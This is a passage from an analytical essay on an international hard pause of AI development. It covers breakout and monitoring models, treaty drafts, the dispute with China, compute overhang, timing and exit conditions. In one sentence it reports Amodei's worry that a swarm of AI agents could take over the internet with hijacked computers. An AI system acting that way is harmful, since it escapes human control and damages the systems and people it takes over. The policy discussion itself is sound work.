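The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Until then, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. After that, the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to them. Even before month 18.9, the countries could still race instead of cooperating.

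Gan chose these values for illustration, and the date depends heavily on them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, cooperation ends sooner, in month 14.8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost the two could never sustain a pause. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying it, makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

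The model's standard for success is also low. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time is enough to deter it, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The treaty proposal says a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and by that standard 32% is far too low. In Gan's model, however, a breakout only means overtaking the leader's frozen level, and in the example the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. The model therefore fits a world in which even a temporary lead is very valuable.

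Gan's most useful point for treaty drafters is that growth in computing power shortens the time to respond. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production to prevent this, but would leave existing chips in place. The draft estimates that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. It accepts a shorter warning to keep the benefits of running today's models.

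A proposal from September 2026 would base the limit on breakout time. It is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would hold AI at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. That margin is meant to leave at least one year to react even if the estimate is badly wrong. If methods improved, the authorities would allow fewer chips or require less capable models.

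According to the proposal, AI might be only one or two years from improving itself without human help. If so, keeping a two-year margin would mean going back to less capable models, and the proposal suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models. That would gain limited time, because comparable models with public weights were only six to eight months behind.

### The dispute over China

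Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. But in the last step of his pacing plan, he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. He welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Researchers at MIRI also recommend hotlines, and say governments could set them up before any treaty.

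The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause before negotiating. Lifland writes that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This addresses the objection that rivals would continue, because the United States would not keep pausing if they did.

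The negotiators would have to be quick. The draft treaty estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan's figure is 12 months, but it comes from the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent support for that group's plan. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

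This reflects a disagreement about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If Amodei is right, democratic countries may be able to gain much of the time they need without a treaty. If Lifland is right, they can't, and the difficulty of reaching a deal with China is no reason to put off seeking one.

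Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country stopped too. His support commits him to little while nobody can meet that condition, but a hard pause is an attempt to meet it.

Sceptics reply that nobody could verify a freeze, so honest countries would stop while others cheated. By the supporters' own figures, this objection holds for small projects. It is much weaker for very large ones, because even a government would struggle to hide a site with 100,000 chips. The MIRI researchers doubted in 2025 that any state had a large secret AI facility. They expected that to change as governments realised what superintelligence would mean for their power, which is one reason they wanted an agreement soon.

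## Whether a hard pause would make AI safer

Even if governments could enforce a halt, it would make AI safer only if people used the time well and lifting the halt didn't undo their progress. Critics worry most about the second condition.

### The overhang argument

The argument that an overhang defeats the purpose of a pause runs as follows:

1. Chips, money and better methods accumulate while developers may not train larger models.
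2. When the halt ends, developers use them all at once, and capabilities jump.
3. A sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual climb.
4. So the halt buys less safety than it seems to, or even does harm.

If the premises are true, a two-year halt is worth less than two extra years of safety research. The claim that the halt would do harm overall is much stronger, because it requires the jump to do more harm than those two years did good.

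Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year. Gan's model of a pause uses the same rate, but this is an assumption, not a measurement of growth in 2026. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) say in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 and that it is unclear whether this can last until 2030.

If available compute kept growing fourfold a year during a two-year halt, a developer could then start a run 4² = 16 times larger than before. If the halt slowed chip growth to 1.5-fold a year, the run could be only 1.5² = 2.25 times larger. Better training methods would multiply either figure. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of eight over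 two years.

| Chip growth during a two-year halt | Jump if methods stand still | Jump if methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 16-fold | 128-fold |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.25-fold | 18-fold |

The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on what happens to chips and research during the halt. Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, expected governments not to restrict hardware, and noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, cheaper chips would provide less than a twofold rise in two years. The rest of the 16-fold rise would require companies to spend about nine times as much on chips they could not yet use for larger training runs. Some might, since a hard pause would let them keep running existing models for customers. A treaty that capped chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would limit the build-up directly.

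Methods might improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips for their experiments. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, investment in compute contributes to progress in algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows that progress as well. But the model assumes that AI can't improve itself through software alone, which is harder to defend now that AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors.

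Regulators could also avoid a jump by raising the limit in steps. If they doubled it on the day the halt ended and then every six months, four doublings would spread the 16-fold rise over 18 months. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, available compute would have grown another eightfold by then, so there would still be an overhang. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that an overhang doesn't matter while the rule is stable and nobody can evade it. The danger is that the limit suddenly collapses. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky worried that this might happen to a ban on large training runs if someone found a new method of scaling up models that its wording did not cover.

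Even then, developers might not be able to use everything at once. Stein-Perlman thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between developers catching up completely and progress resuming at its old rate. Developers learn from each run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A commenter replied that a cap could push researchers towards much more efficient methods, which might work better still once they had more compute. Stein-Perlman would be surprised if the labs weren't already looking for such methods.

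### Evidence from other technologies

If overhangs were common, some past technologies should have stalled for outside reasons and then caught up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still during the Second World War and made little progress until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again.

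The bandwidth of optical cables did catch up after a pause, but a hard engineering problem caused the pause, not a ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, where it was titled *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, also considered the US navy between the world wars. Its growth looked a little like an overhang, but the navies of the other great powers showed nothing similar.

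AI Impacts suggests some reasons for this. A ban scares off investors and students, who don't all come back when it ends. It also reduces demand for whatever the technology needs, and AI is a major market for the chips it uses, whereas racing cars were never a major market for jet engines. Finally, governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed a year later under strict guidelines.

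This is fairly good evidence against treating a jump as the default, though none of the cases closely resembles AI. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If bans tend to outlast their purpose, a pause is less likely to end suddenly but more likely to become permanent, which is also awkward for supporters.

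People on both sides of the debate accept that sudden jumps are more dangerous than gradual progress. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk comes from sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones, and can correct mistakes as they appear. After a large jump, they may not have time to do either. But a 2.25-fold jump in compute is only about seven months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate, and the halt would have given researchers two years to prepare for it.

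### Whether safety research needs new models

Those two years would do little to improve safety if researchers can't learn much from the models they already have. Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would leave them with little to learn. Researchers improve their methods by testing them and seeing what fails, and a pause would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

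Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a test of how alignment research would fare under a pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and much of that work turned out to be of little use. The advances she found most impressive, such as training models on human feedback, also made the models more useful. If alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, it is hard to stop one without hurting the other.

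In the discussion below Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), David Manheim again complained that proposals were being misread. He said almost nobody in the debate meant a halt like the open letter's. He wanted a moratorium that led to lasting restrictions on dangerous systems, while research continued and regulators allowed particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe. He compared this to a ban on nuclear tests that still lets laboratories study nuclear power. Barnett answered that tens of thousands of people had signed the letter and that it was reasonable to take their words at face value.

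Manheim's reply addresses the claim that a pause would stop all safety research, but it doesn't fully answer Belrose. Researchers limited to existing models could miss problems that appear in stronger ones. Belrose also expected governments to check safety projects for anything that might improve capabilities, which would slow the projects down. The MIRI draft treaty would create this difficulty because it restricts research that makes general-purpose models more capable.

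Her claim that researchers can learn little from current models is much weaker now than in 2023. Amodei agrees with her about the models of that time, but calls today's "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If a pause limited researchers to the models of late 2026, they would therefore have real misbehaviour to study.

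### Now or later

If stronger models make better research subjects and better research assistants, it may make sense to wait before pausing. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists an early version of this argument, which is also the rationale for the "surgical" pause. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) similarly finds that, under many of the assumptions it tests, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

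Katja Grace argues against waiting in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a short post from mid-2026. She says governments can't stop AI as soon as they decide it is dangerous, and development would continue while they worked out how. By the time everyone is confident that the models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin. She also rejects the idea that a country has a fixed supply of willingness to pause and should save it for when it matters, because a first pause would create the machinery for a second and show the public that pausing is possible.

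Some commenters doubted that practice would help. One pointed out that many people seemed less willing to accept restrictions after the pandemic, and another thought there was about an even chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. A third took the export controls on Anthropic's models as a sign that the American government could act quickly when alarmed. Others replied that governments might notice a danger in development too late. Several complained that Grace did not specify what "pause now" meant, which makes the proposal hard to assess.

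Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that a later pause would be harder to impose. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby fiercely to keep going. A model good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because improvements in capability are easier to measure. If one person with such a model could do a research team's work in a garage, inspectors would have much more trouble finding illegal projects. Dickens admits that mass unemployment might instead make a pause easier by turning many people against AI.

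His argument about research is the strongest of these, because the same ability that makes a late pause useful also makes it hard to enforce. Waiting also looked more attractive in 2023, when models could contribute little to safety research, than it does now. The two sides may be closer in practice than they seem, because Dickens notes that AI may already be at human level by the time governments are ready for a pause, so someone who wants a pause in two years has reason to start preparing now.

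### The cost of delay

A halt also delays any benefits of the systems it forbids. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today are counted.

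Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts the structure of this argument but disagrees about how much delay it permits. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which loss one counts.

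Let *b* be the yearly background risk and *R* the chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic if someone built it today. Waiting another year is worthwhile if *R* falls by more than about *b*(1 − *R*), since the delay loses nothing if superintelligence would have been a disaster anyway. Suppose *R* starts at 20%, the first year of safety research cuts it by 4 percentage points, and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before.

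| What the delay puts at risk | Background risk per year | Years worth waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today (Bostrom's figure) | 2.5% | 1 |
| Lives of people alive today (Carlsmith's figure) | 0.75% | 3 |
| Humanity's future | 0.1% | 6 |

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure, which assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, is too high. Their larger disagreement is over future generations, and Carlsmith thinks ignoring them would be a glaring moral omission. He expects an ideally coordinated world to slow down for at least several years. But he criticises supporters who would pause over a risk of 1% or less, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming, because they ignore the dangers that continue during a pause.

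Carlsmith worries most that, without ideal coordination, a halt would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. The United States and China have no equally trusted neutral body between them, so an international halt might lead to a single joint project, or to one country using military force to restrain the rest. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still thinks serious efforts to restrain AI are worthwhile, and that even temporary success could make a significant difference.

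### Whether a halt would ever end

Barnett gave between a 10% and a 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. A legislature might choose this openly, or might keep extending a short halt. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that if the law required companies to prove their systems safe, they might not manage it for decades. The overhang would make the halt harder to end, because the longer it lasted, the more governments would fear the jump in AI capabilities afterward.

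Barnett also thinks a long halt would need oppressive enforcement. He suggests that about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023, should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computation had halved every two or three years, so even if an international ban made hardware roughly ten times more expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Governments would then have to watch small groups everywhere and suppress ordinary research. Any country that broke the halt could become immensely rich, so he doubts it could last more than a few decades without a global police state.

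One commenter replied that states would give up the pause before accepting totalitarian rule, and that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause doesn't depend on the pause being indefinite. Barnett pointed out that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies, but said he was much less certain about the case against a brief pause. Manheim thought it foolhardy not to build a stop button just because nobody yet knew how much time safety research would need.

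The incentive to race ahead while others pause may be weaker than Barnett supposes. Carlsmith imagines two countries that face a 50% chance of extinction if the first rushes to superintelligence, 60% if the second gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the second country holds back, rushing would raise the first country's own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it may well prefer to hold back too, even without enforcement. This works only if both governments believe that the danger is real.

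Carlsmith agrees with Barnett that the surveillance needed to stop all research into better algorithms would be extremely frightening, but he thinks a large coalition could do without it for a few years by controlling compute. At the estimated rate of progress he cites, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Barnett's objection is therefore strong against a halt of several decades but much weaker against one of two or three years.

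Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for an exit condition that would keep a halt from dragging on. A fixed date is easy to verify, but reaching it wouldn't show that AI had become safe, and developers could spend the halt's last months preparing a surge. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted the halt to continue a reason to cause an accident. None of the comparable arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed set a goal that would end the whole agreement once met.

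Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the halt for two years or let it lapse. Any member could leave because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The proposal answers Barnett well, because the halt ends unless governments decide otherwise, but it answers the overhang argument poorly. At the fourfold rate of growth, five years of unused compute would allow a 1,024-fold jump, and even 1.5-fold growth a year would allow a nearly eightfold one. The MIRI draft is safer in this respect, since a country that wanted to leave would first have to surrender its larger chip clusters.

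Carlsmith would have developers meet a safety standard before each new stage of development, with restrictions staying in place afterwards, rather than lift the halt all at once. Between rival countries, this raises a problem that a simple halt avoids. To judge whether an American model was safe enough, international inspectors might need to see how its developer had built it, and the United States would assume that anything they saw would soon reach China. If it did, secret projects could use those methods to catch up sooner, which would shorten the time the halt could safely last.
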